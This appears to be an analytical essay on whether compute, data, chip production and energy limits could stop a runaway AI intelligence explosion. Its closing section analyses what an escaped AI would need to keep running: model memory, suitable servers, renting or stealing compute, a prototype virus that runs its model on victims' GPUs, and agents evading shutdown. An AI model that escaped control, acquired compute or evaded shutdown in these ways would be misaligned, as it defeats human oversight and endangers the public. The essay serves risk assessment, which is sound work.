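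The factory estimates also describe firms that hire more workers, not firms whose workers become cleverer or think faster. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster AI progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times faster. If they are right, better researchers would make much faster progress with the same chips, but this is eight people's guess about a situation none of them has seen.

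Davidson also estimates ρ by considering what ceiling on the speed-up is plausible. He finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers working in a laboratory today could not speed up its software progress tenfold, since they could run smaller trials, stop failures early, think of better ideas and tune every layer of the software. He therefore expects ρ to lie between −0.2 and 0, which puts the ceiling at 32 or higher. Much of his conclusion depends on this step, which rests on his own judgement and his conversations with AI researchers. A sceptic could accept that the ceiling is low, and Davidson concedes that this position is worth exploring.

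His last reply is that there may be several routes to better AI and only one has to work, whereas in the formula the scarcer input limits all progress. A laboratory short of chips could extrapolate from small trials, design better experiments, improve the software around a finished model or have models generate their own training data. Research would shift towards whichever route needed the least extra compute.

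In a July 2026 METR experiment reported by Cunningham and colleagues, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their gains roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars, including the cost of their experiments. Human contributors cost about $2,500 in labour for each 1% of extra speed, and their returns fell much more slowly. METR plotted the agents' results from a single run, so the exact plateau is unreliable. The result still counts against the idea that a laboratory can make up for any shortage by buying more AI labour. However, a lack of ideas rather than chips seems to have limited these agents, and a better model might make further gains.

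### Cheaper experiments

Davidson's more fundamental reply is that researchers need experiments, not chips as such. If a new algorithm halves the compute it takes to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can train twice as many of those models. Better software therefore provides both more AI researchers and more experiments for them to run.

This removes the fixed ceiling from the formula. If K stands for the number of experiments and both K and L double, Y doubles too, whatever the value of ρ:

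[α(2K)^ρ + (1−α)(2L)^ρ]^(1/ρ) = 2Y

As long as the compute needed for experiments and for AI labour falls at the same rate, the ceiling rises in step with the software, and the condition for runaway progress is again r > 1. If the compute needed for experiments falls more slowly and ρ is negative, the pace of experiments limits the pace of research.

A sceptic can answer that researchers learn little from experiments that use little compute and only match last year's models, because they want to know how a method performs in training runs close to the size of their largest. If a useful trial takes 1% of a company's compute, the company can run a hundred trials at a time. Better algorithms will not change that number, because they improve the trial models and the flagship model alike, and each trial still takes 1% of the chips.

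Davidson replies that laboratories may be able to learn enough from trials that use ever smaller fractions of their compute. He adds that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, which reduced the number of near-frontier trials that anyone could run. This is good evidence against a strict bottleneck, in which extra researchers would have achieved nothing as trials became scarcer. It is much weaker evidence if the improvement came partly from the growing size of the training runs, because that growth would stop on a fixed stock of chips.

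Davidson puts the chance of a software explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%, though he calls the numbers very tentative. He defines an explosion as a gain of at least five orders of magnitude in effective training compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) in under a year, with no new hardware. If software improvements alone tripled effective compute each year, a gain that large would take more than ten years. His estimate is therefore compatible with a much higher chance of a smaller explosion.

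He expects bottlenecks to make little difference while AI supplies 10 to 1,000 times as much research labour as people do, and a large difference at 100,000 times. This somewhat understates their effect in the early stages. Within his own range for ρ, a thousandfold rise in labour could speed up progress by a factor of 10 or 32, depending on the value chosen.

### Evidence from four AI companies

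Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to measure the elasticity inside AI companies. They used the fact that compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages over the previous decade. A company that can easily replace researchers with compute should respond by buying a lot more compute per researcher, whereas one that needs the two in fixed proportions should hardly change the mix. The elasticity is the slope of the relationship:

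ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu gathered 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. The slope was 2.58, which would make compute and labour easy substitutes.

They then repeated the analysis with near-frontier experiments in place of raw compute. They calculated a company's number of experiments by dividing its research compute by the compute of its training runs. The estimate dropped to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The result reversed because training runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, even though compute became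 cheaper.

The two estimates have opposite implications for an explosion. If σ is above 1, Whitfill and Wu's condition for runaway progress is the familiar r > 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion would require discoveries to become easier as software improved, in which case human researchers alone could produce one. They consider that fairly implausible. Whitfill and Wu assume that better algorithms do not allow more of the experiments that matter, which Davidson disputes.

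The data are too weak to show which version is right. The companies do not publish how their research compute has changed over time, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and every year. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's experiments used nine times as much compute as its final training runs that year. The two figures may use different definitions, and an error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio were constant. But if it changed over the decade, the second estimate could be badly wrong, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, because they in effect assumed that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

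The second version's better fit is no reason to prefer it, even though it explains 98% of the variation in the data and the first explains 86%. Research compute in this dataset is training compute divided by three, so training compute appears on both sides of the second equation, which almost guarantees a close fit.

The first version's estimate depends on the data and method used. It fell to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when Whitfill and Wu used only the years from 2020. When they calculated the price of compute differently, it fell to 0.89, just below the threshold. They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every test, which is fair for the second version, whose estimates all stayed near or below zero. Both later worked on the September 2026 study by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls these findings inconclusive.

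Ho and Whitfill consider the case in between, with σ equal to 1. A fixed stock of compute then sets no ceiling, but it makes extra labour count for less. They estimate that about two-thirds of research spending goes on compute. In a competitive market, labour would then account for the remaining third of research effort, so r would have to exceed 3 for progress to run away. Their figures for OpenAI's staff, compute and software progress give an r of about 1. They had also estimated r from the number of published papers in several fields, and those estimates are all below 3.

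Forethought's simulation of a software explosion made a much smaller reduction for the same reason, from 4 to 3. Dividing the 4 by three instead, with the other steps unchanged, would lower the simulation's median r from 1.2 to about 0.5. So changing only the adjustment for compute is enough to reverse the forecast, even without a hard ceiling.

Ho and Whitfill think that researchers would now learn more from experiments than from further modelling. A company could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and see how much each group discovers, or check how often methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Only the few companies that can afford a frontier training run could do the second test at full scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions, such as replacing human labour with AI labour. Companies could also ask their research managers how much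 faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

### Gains that depend on scale

Most of these arguments assume that an algorithm that doubles efficiency does so in training runs of any size. If the large gains appear only in large runs, a fixed stock of chips would slow progress even if experiments used no compute.

Earlier evidence supported the assumption. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the study behind Epoch's eight-month halving time for training compute, tested statistical models in which algorithms could also change how steeply performance improves with scale, and found that such changes had contributed almost nothing. It estimated a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

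Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small language models, removed or replaced one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements were worth less than a factor of two. Together they made a modern model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older design for processing text. Multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7, which overstates the progress. Even with published estimates for things the team could not test well, such as better data, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

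Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain when they varied the size of the models. The Transformer, the 2017 design that underlies today's language models, pulls further ahead of the LSTM as training runs grow. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy level of performance and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gave it a 352-fold advantage. Developers gained another factor of 3.7 by correcting how they divided compute between larger models and more data. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to the Transformer and this correction make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that the researchers could reconstruct. In small training runs, algorithms may have become only about 20 times as efficient over a decade, a slower improvement than that of hardware.

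The second of those changes casts doubt on Davidson's hope that small experiments will be enough. In 2020, researchers published a rule for dividing compute, and later work traced its errors partly to the small models they had tested. Following the rule wasted little compute at those sizes but more as training runs grew. Gundlach and colleagues infer that limiting compute would make improvements of this kind harder to discover as well as less valuable.

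Scale dependence also casts doubt on estimates of r, which divide growth in software efficiency by growth in research effort. Any efficiency growth from larger training runs would end when the stock of chips stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern models, each trained on more compute than the last. The series becomes about 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but shows no growth when compared with a standard Transformer, because every model in it has the same twofold advantage over that baseline.

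Forethought has since accepted, in an essay mainly about data, that algorithms might improve only half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve r and could very plausibly block a software explosion. Forethought's median r of 1.2 already includes a reduction from 3 to 1.7 for a similar reason, so halving it again would partly count the same effect twice. But even a further cut of a fifth would bring r below the threshold of 1.

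The exact numbers are uncertain because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 352-fold advantage is an extrapolation to vastly larger training runs. Better settings for the LSTM might also narrow the gap. The finding that scale matters is more reliable than the estimated size of the effect, since the two large changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues made the measured difference in scaling 25% larger or smaller. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out reasoning models, which improve their answers by working through a problem at length.

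Cunningham and colleagues treat the evidence for scale dependence as conclusive and work through an extreme case, in which capability is C = min(A, T) · T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips.

One reply is that developers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected their own runs to keep growing. With a fixed stock of chips, people or AI systems would have a reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. If such methods exist, rapid self-improvement on fixed compute remains possible. The 20-fold gain in small runs over a decade is discouraging, but the best-funded researchers were mostly not looking for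 such methods during that period.

### Scarce data

Some sceptics make the same kind of argument about data. Language models have improved partly by training on exponentially growing amounts of text, and the supply of text can't keep growing that fast. Forethought replies that better software, by definition, gets the same ability from less compute and less data. Researchers can also reuse the same data in different experiments.

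Data quality is a harder problem. Companies have improved it by filtering internet text and paying experts to demonstrate their work. Once AI surpasses those experts, it will have to produce better examples itself. Today's models also learned about the Transformer from millions of posts, tutorials and programs that people had written, but no such material will exist for a technique that an AI system has just invented.

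Forethought accepts that both problems would slow an explosion but argues that it would still accelerate. Suppose AI would otherwise need four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If both steps take 50% longer, the first takes six months and the second takes six weeks, which is still much shorter. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an explosion. It is less confident about the period before the explosion, because AI has little data from which to learn research judgement, and that shortage might significantly delay the automation of AI research.

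The reply works only if the handicap stays about the same at every step. Forethought expects that AI, by thinking about each training example for a long time, will produce better ones than any human could. If each improvement required longer thinking than the last, the delay would grow as AI advanced. With a fixed stock of chips, that thinking would also take compute away from experiments.

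## How fast chips, power and factories can grow

No AI company works with a fixed stock of chips for long. The industry has been adding compute about as fast as researchers have been improving algorithms, so a software explosion that ran short of chips would stall only until more arrived. But today's growth comes from plans that companies made years ago, so it is a poor guide to how quickly they could add chips if millions of AI researchers suddenly needed ten times as many.

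### From a decision to a working chip

The company that designs an AI chip often owns no chip factories, as is the case with Nvidia. A factory, or fab, usually one run by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, prints the design onto silicon wafers. Other companies make the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and a step called packaging joins the two. The chips then go into servers in a data centre, which needs electricity to run them. A shortage at any stage delays the working machine, even if everything else is plentiful.

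In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, an essay for Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) roughly estimate how long it takes to improve chips and make more of them. Fabs can start printing a new design within weeks, but making as many chips as already exist takes about a year. They inferred the one-year figure from Nvidia's AI chip revenue, which had been doubling every 12 months. New manufacturing technology takes months to install in existing fabs, and a new fab takes years to build.

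Data centres are built faster than fabs. Epoch AI tracks their construction through satellite images, permits and company disclosures, and found that a site drawing a gigawatt of power can be ready in two years or less (Epoch AI, 2025).

Electricity is harder to arrange for the largest sites. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) covers more than 350 announced projects of over 100 megawatts each. Developers of the largest projects, AI campuses of several gigawatts, plan to build and run their own off-grid power supply. Others plan to combine a grid connection with some on-site generation. Few companies would choose to run a power station if the grid could supply them in time, so these plans suggest it is harder to obtain a grid connection than a building.

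What limits growth depends on what a company wants. If it wants more chips next year, it has to compete for the output of existing fabs and memory plants, because a new fab could not open in time. If it wants several gigawatts in one place, the limit is probably electricity.

Money could become a limit too. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%. Three more doublings would take it to about 11%. In June, Epoch expected that by the third quarter, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would together have more capital spending than cash from their operations. They would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or run down their savings. In its August case study of Anthropic, however, Epoch concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

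### How fast compute is growing

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) has the longest record of large AI systems, covering more than 500 machines from 2019 to 2025. The performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months, because each year they had 1.6 times as many chips and each chip was 1.6 times as fast. Systems with more than 10,000 chips were rare in 2019, but by 2024 xAI had one with 200,000.

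More recent measurements show similar growth. The table gives compute in units of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, so that chips of different speeds can be added together.

| What is growing | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of the leading AI supercomputers | 9 months | 2019–2025 |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | 10 months | since mid-2024 |
| Compute of the largest data centre | 7 months | since August 2024 |
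| Compute of all AI chips sold per quarter | 9 months | since 2024 |
| Efficiency of algorithms for training language models | about 8 months | 2012–2023 |

In September 2024 the largest site had the compute of about 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of May 2026 the largest had the compute of about 760,000. Compute at the record sites has grown faster than power, so companies must also be getting more compute from each watt. The doubling times for compute and power imply that compute per watt has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year.

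The largest AI data center in November 2026 was the one Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, with capacity for about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks it just ahead of Colossus 2, which has 946 megawatts. It compares both with the city of San Diego, which uses about 800 megawatts on average. About one in five of the capacity estimates is likely to be wrong by a factor of more than 1.4, so the order of the top two is uncertain.

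The sites under construction would not keep up this pace. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, the largest planned site that Epoch tracks, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. That is 2.2 times New Carlisle's capacity today, compared with about 3.5 times if capacity doubled every ten months. Epoch includes only projects where construction has started, so a very fast builder could still overtake Fairwater. But because construction takes up to two years, most sites that could be the largest in early 2028 should already be visible.

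Growth in the world's supply of AI chips has also slowed since its peak. The compute sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and about 2.5-fold a year from 2024. Epoch AI sees signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Individual suppliers can still grow quickly for short periods. Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs, a type of AI chip, in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The newer chips were also more powerful, so Epoch AI estimates that the total compute shipped doubled.

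Hardware has kept pace with software. Davidson and colleagues cite Epoch figures from before 2025 in which, each year, training compute grew 4.2-fold and algorithms became three times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounted for more than half of that progress. If the supply of new chips had stopped, progress would have slowed by more than half.

Automation could speed up software progress sooner than chip production. Forethought guessed that full automation would make software progress eight times faster, so software efficiency, which now doubles every eight months, would double every month. The supply of chips would still double every nine months at first, because new fabs would take time to build.

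### Three feedback loops

AI could also take over the work of designing and making chips. Davidson and colleagues describe three feedback loops, each of which gives AI developers more useful compute, which they can use to make better AI. Their estimates, which they call very rough, are these:

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Room to grow (factors of ten) |
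|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 12 |
| Chip technology | Research at Nvidia, TSMC and their suppliers | Many months to print new chips | 65% | 6 |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories | Years to build fabs | 80% | 5 |

Each percentage is the chance that one loop, working alone, would keep progress accelerating once AI had taken over the work. The chance rises to 75% for software and chip technology together, and to 90% for all three loops. None of these figures accounts for regulation, war or other human obstacles. The loops most likely to run away are also the slowest, so people would have more warning of a runaway that depended on hardware than of one that came from software alone.

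The case for the chip technology loop is based on the history of computing. Davidson and colleagues estimate that each doubling of research effort in the past led to about five doublings in the computation a dollar could buy. They expect a lower figure in future, because AI would at first replace only researchers' thinking and because chips are nearing physical limits. Progress would still accelerate if the figure stayed above one.

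But better chips take effect gradually. Suppose a design twice as good as today's went into production tomorrow. After a year, there would be as many new chips as old ones, and the world would have 50% more compute than if factories had kept making the old design. By contrast, an algorithm twice as efficient can double the useful work of every existing chip as soon as companies install it.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over chip research later than software research, because the experiments are physical and much of the knowledge passes between specialists inside companies that have no reason to share it with AI developers. They expect AI to take over chip production last, since it involves everything from mining to construction, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly compared with other areas of AI.

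The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "fast takeoff" as a move from human-level AI to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. Davidson and colleagues consider this very unlikely, because compute is limited and a new AI model takes about three months to train. They cite a model of AI takeoff in which the transition takes months even under very aggressive assumptions.

They find three slower or more uneven outcomes fairly plausible. Progress might begin at about the speed of 2020–2024 and accelerate only as robots expand the chip industry. Software might improve by about three orders of magnitude and then stall until hardware caught up. Or software might improve by at least six orders of magnitude, producing AI good enough to shorten the hardware delays before progress slowed noticeably. The hardware objection is strong against the first two outcomes, at least for a time. It is weaker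 against the third, because the delays it relies on would shrink when they were most needed to slow AI progress.

The loops also differ in how many people a runaway would involve. A software explosion could happen inside one company, most likely in the United States. An expansion of chip production would need mines, power stations and builders in many countries, perhaps including China and the Gulf states, and would be very hard to hide.

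### Factories built by robots

In principle, robots could greatly shorten the production loop. If twice as many robots can build twice as many factories and robots in the same time, the industry grows at a steady exponential rate. If the robots also get better at building, each doubling takes less time than the last. Davidson and colleagues expect innovation to make up for scarcer raw materials, as it has in the past, although a fast expansion would leave less time to find substitutes.

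They point to biology to show that very fast doubling is possible. Two fruit flies can become about 200 in eight days, roughly one doubling a day, and each fly's brain is a small computer. They think machines designed to copy themselves as fast as possible might be faster still, though they admit that a fly's brain cannot run arbitrary software. The comparison shows that physics allows something that computes to copy itself quickly. It is weak evidence for how fast chip factories could multiply, because they need extremely pure materials and some of the most precise machines ever made.

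Robots would also have to take over the work of a fab's suppliers. If they did only the final assembly of the fab, they would still have to wait for its lithography machines, which print the circuits. Producing those machines more quickly would require automating the factories that make their parts, and then the factories that make the tools for those factories. The largest delays would probably be eliminated last.

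Increasing production to 100,000 times today's level takes about 17 doublings. That would take about 17 years if production doubled every year, or about 17 months if it doubled every month. No measurement shows which rate is closer to what robots could achieve, because no industry has yet come near to building itself without people.

### Energy, heat and the Landauer bound

All the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, which the data centre has to remove. Epoch assumes that cooling and other overheads raise a site's peak demand by 20% to 40% above what the computing equipment draws. A site with a fixed supply of power and cooling can compute more only if each operation uses less energy.

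Physics sets a minimum for this energy in ordinary computing. When a computer erases one bit of information, it must release heat of at least

E = k · T · ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. This is the Landauer bound, after the physicist Rolf Landauer. At room temperature it comes to about 3 × 10^−21 joules.

Today's hardware uses far more energy than the minimum for erasing a bit. By January 2026, the world's AI chips had the compute of more than 15 million H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). That is roughly 670 watts per H100 equivalent. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at a precision common in training, so each operation uses around 7 × 10^−13 joules, more than 200 million times the minimum for one bit. The real gap is smaller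 because one operation involves many bits. Davidson and colleagues estimate that efficiency could improve by about six more orders of magnitude, which would be consistent with each operation erasing a few hundred bits.

They think the current way of making chips could deliver only about two of those six. At the 1.4-fold yearly improvement per watt implied by the record data centres, even two would last more than a decade. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might in theory go below the Landauer bound, but nobody builds AI chips that way.

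One estimate of the limit on chip production is based on how much energy people could capture. Earth-based sources would allow about five orders of magnitude more chips. Starting from 10 gigawatts, an increase that large would take hundreds of times as much electricity as the world now generates. All the sun's output would allow nine orders of magnitude more.

These limits do rule out infinite progress. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* accepts that progress from software, chip technology and chip production will each level off eventually. But the limits are too distant to protect against the dangers in Amodei's scenario, which would arrive long before AI had used up even the first of the two orders of magnitude of improvement that ordinary chips may still have left.

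### An engineer's case for nearer limits

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks the practical limits are much closer. He helped develop widely used methods for running AI models on less hardware. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he argues that people who expect superintelligence treat computation as abstract and forget that it is a physical process.

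Dettmers's main technical point concerns memory, which the Landauer bound leaves out. A processor has to fetch the numbers it works on, and he says the resources needed to move them rise with the square of the distance. Smaller transistors have made arithmetic efficient but have helped much less with moving data. Memory now takes up almost all the area of a chip. He argues that engineers could easily add far more arithmetic units, but most would sit idle waiting for data.

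Dettmers believes graphics processors, the chips behind most AI, reached their best performance for the money around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have relied on improvements they can make only once. They added special circuits for matrix arithmetic and faster memory, then cut the precision of the numbers from 16 bits to 8 and then 4. He thinks there is little room to reduce precision further. He expects the gains from better arrangements of chips within a rack or data centre to run out in 2026 or 2027.

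Each further step in AI capability takes exponentially more compute. Dettmers argues that companies could pay for these steps with roughly linear increases in spending as long as chips improved exponentially, but that without better chips, spending has to grow exponentially. In December 2025, he estimated that this kind of scaling could continue for one or two more years.

He rejects recursive self-improvement for the same reasons. He argues that a superintelligence would still face diminishing returns and would find little to improve, because the Transformer is already close to the best design that physics allows. He also thinks it could do little to speed up the development, manufacture and testing of memory. He is equally doubtful about robots, because the large amounts of physical-world data needed to train them are expensive to collect. If he is right about robots, the production loop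 would stay slow even after AI had taken over the intellectual work.

Dan Fu, who works on chip-level software at the AI company Together AI, replied within a week. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case that developers waste most of their hardware's capacity. Leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and chips answering users' requests often use less than 10%. Fu adds that the models people were using in 2025 had been trained on older chips, so their performance did not yet reflect what the newest clusters made possible. The two men continued the argument in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026).

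Fu's reply delays the limit but does not remove it. Raising utilisation from 20% to 100% would give a one-time fivefold gain in training, equal to about a year and a half of progress in algorithms at the threefold annual rate. Even that is optimistic, since utilisation is low partly because of the wait for data that Dettmers describes.

Measured chip performance is a bigger problem for Dettmers. Chips in the leading supercomputers became 1.6 times as fast each year between 2019 and 2025, after he thinks progress peaked. He can answer that these gains came from the one-off improvements he describes, and that performance per chip is not performance per dollar. But the list of one-off improvements has been growing for years, and nobody can know in advance that it is complete. *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* also quotes an earlier passage in which he predicted that computers would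 meet hard physical boundaries "within a couple of years".

Dettmers's claim that AI designs are near their physical optimum looks weakest when they are compared with the brain. If Forethought's comparison of AI training with human learning is even roughly right, the brain learns far more efficiently than AI does. Dettmers cites the brain as evidence for his claim, because a pregnant woman could not supply enough energy for a larger one, but a data centre doesn't have that constraint. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and the New Carlisle data centre can supply its computers with as much power as 50 million brains use.

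Even if he is right about chips and they never get any faster, the compute in leading clusters would still grow 1.6-fold a year if companies kept adding chips at the 2019–2025 rate. It would double about every 18 months instead of every nine. Power and money would run short sooner, because all the growth would have to come from buying and powering more chips. Progress in AI would slow considerably over several years, which is a serious objection to forecasts of endless acceleration.

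### The chips that already exist

A limit on growth does not remove existing chips, and better software makes them more useful. If the total has grown in line with sales since the January 2026 count, it passed the equivalent of 30 million H100s later that year. In July, Epoch AI put worldwide power demand from AI compute at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's demand.

Better algorithms could get more work out of these chips, but how much more depends on the scale effects that Gundlach and colleagues found. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the same chips could do 27 times as much useful work after three years. If only the gains that also appear in small training runs continued, at about 20-fold per decade, the chips could do about 2.5 times as much, which would make a software explosion unlikely. But both figures concern training, and the cost of running a model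 of a given ability has fallen faster than the cost of training one.

Dettmers's own forecast supports this. He notes that small companies with modest resources, such as the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and Z.ai, have built models close to the best. He also expects that better software could let anyone run a model of about 300 billion parameters as efficiently as OpenAI or Anthropic run theirs. He presents this as a warning to investors in large data centres, but it also matters for the risk of a runaway. Even if the best models stop improving much, capable models could spread to many more machines, outside the control of the companies that now run them.

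The time it takes to build factories is a much better argument against runaway self-improvement than against the earlier steps of the scenario, in which agents escape, steal access to hardware and spread. Those agents can use chips that people have already built and connected, as the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did. To rule out a dangerous swarm on hardware grounds, a critic would have to show that it needs more compute than the world already has.

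## What an escaped AI needs in order to keep running

The world's existing chips could run a very large number of AI agents, but an escaped system would have to get hold of some of those chips and keep them. Rob T. Lee calls the cost of doing so a "leash". Ordinary botnets avoid this cost because their malware runs on almost any device.

John Thickstun emphasizes the scarcity of computing hardware more than its cost. He thinks there is "very little computing infrastructure out there in the world" that could host today's best models, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Kevin Hamlen told CBS News that criminals will pose a danger only when they have dedicated computing resources "for a long enough period of time".

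### The memory that one copy needs

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token, the chips read parameters from memory, so the whole model normally has to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. The memory needed, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. Developers often train models at 16 bits per parameter and compress them to 8 or 4 bits before running them, usually with a small loss of quality.

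Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral AI, has a stated size of 1.05 trillion parameters. The table compares it with three much smaller open-weight models that researchers have used in tests of self-replication, all from the Qwen series by the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 8 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 1,050 GB | 525 GB |
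| Qwen3.5-122B | 122 billion | 122 GB | 61 GB |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 9 GB | 4.5 GB |

Nvidia's RTX 5090, one of the most powerful consumer graphics cards, has 32 GB of memory. Mistral Large 4 would need at least 17 of these cards if each parameter were stored in 4 bits, and 33 at 8 bits. A data-centre server with eight H100 chips has 640 GB, which is enough for the 4-bit version and leaves about 115 GB for keeping track of the tasks in progress. The 8-bit version needs a newer server, such as one with eight H200 chips and 1,128 GB. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed, because the next token may use different parameters.

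OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their best models, so outsiders can't do this calculation for them. Those models may be several times larger than Mistral Large 4, or smaller. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes frontier models as relatively small and calls it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster of chips.

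### How many servers could host a large model

The January 2026 count put the world's AI chips at more than 15 million H100 equivalents, a measure of computing speed. Many of the chips are newer ones that each count as several H100s. If the average chip counts as 2.5, there were roughly 750,000 suitable eight-chip servers, most with more memory than an H100 server. If every chip were an H100, there would have been about 1.9 million. The number of servers has probably about doubled since January.

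Thickstun is right that suitable hosts are scarce compared with ordinary devices. The Kimwolf botnet alone had 1.8 million Android devices, about as many as the higher estimate of suitable servers worldwide. Most of those servers are in the data centres of large companies, which have a strong financial reason to track what runs on them.

However, a dangerous swarm would need only a tiny share of these servers. A server can read the weights once and use them for many requests at the same time, so one copy can drive many agents. If each copy drove 20 agents, each agent would have almost 6 GB of the spare memory in the H100 server. The roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would then need 35 servers, fewer than one in 20,000 of the January total even on the lower estimate. Servers are too scarce for every hijacked machine to run a copy of a leading model, but that scarcity would not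 prevent a swarm of this size from running.

The swarm doesn't need a copy of the model on every machine. A few dozen servers could run the model and direct a million hijacked cameras and routers, which would carry only ordinary malware and cost as little as they do in any other botnet. Lee's comparison is therefore fair for the servers but not for the rest of the network. This kind of swarm is easier to disable than one in which every device runs the model, because defenders who found the servers could cut off new instructions to the other devices. The malware would stay on those devices until somebody removed it.

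### Who pays for the chips

A small swarm would not cost much to run. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, an eight-chip server costs $24 an hour, and 35 servers cost about $20,000 a day, or $7 million a year. A successful ransomware gang could afford that, and so could an AI system that was good at fraud. Lee is right that the swarm needs an income and that an ordinary botnet needs almost none. But the swarm's cost is tiny compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that Amodei fears.

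Anthony Aguirre says an escaped system could rent chips or use someone else's unnoticed. Once it was running on outside chips, it could spread by hacking more hardware or obtaining money such as Bitcoin, he told reporters in a story published by Hürriyet Daily News. Thickstun argues that agents would need human help to obtain many chips. The two views are compatible, because a cloud provider that rents servers to a fraudulent customer unknowingly gives that help.

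Renting compute leaves records, because the customer needs an account and a way to pay. Providers can also check identities or refuse large orders from strangers. These checks would slow down a careless agent, but AI models have been learning to get past obstacles of this kind. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests in which models had to pass the identity checks required for financial services and buy compute from a cloud provider. The best models did better at simplified versions of getting money and compute than at the later stages of replication.

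Stealing computing power would cost an escaped AI less than renting it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, describes a prototype computer virus built by researchers from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow. The virus uses an open-weight model to break into computers, then runs the model on the victims' graphics chips to work out how to infect more machines. Clark, who writes the newsletter, is a co-founder of Anthropic but did not build the virus.

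In the prototype, the victims pay for the compute, which in principle removes most of the cost that Lee expected attackers to bear. But suitable chips are still scarce, and the virus can run its model only on machines that have them, so stealing compute weakens Thickstun's objection less than Lee's.

### From separate skills to a complete copy

Researchers began testing models for self-replication well before any was likely to manage it. By 2023 they were calling the relevant abilities "autonomous replication and adaptation", which covers acquiring compute, copying weights to new servers and adapting to shutdown attempts. In 2024, METR described "rogue replication", in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, as a distinct threat. *The Closing Window* adds that such a system would not necessarily be dangerous, since it might spread widely without being able to cause large-scale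 harm.

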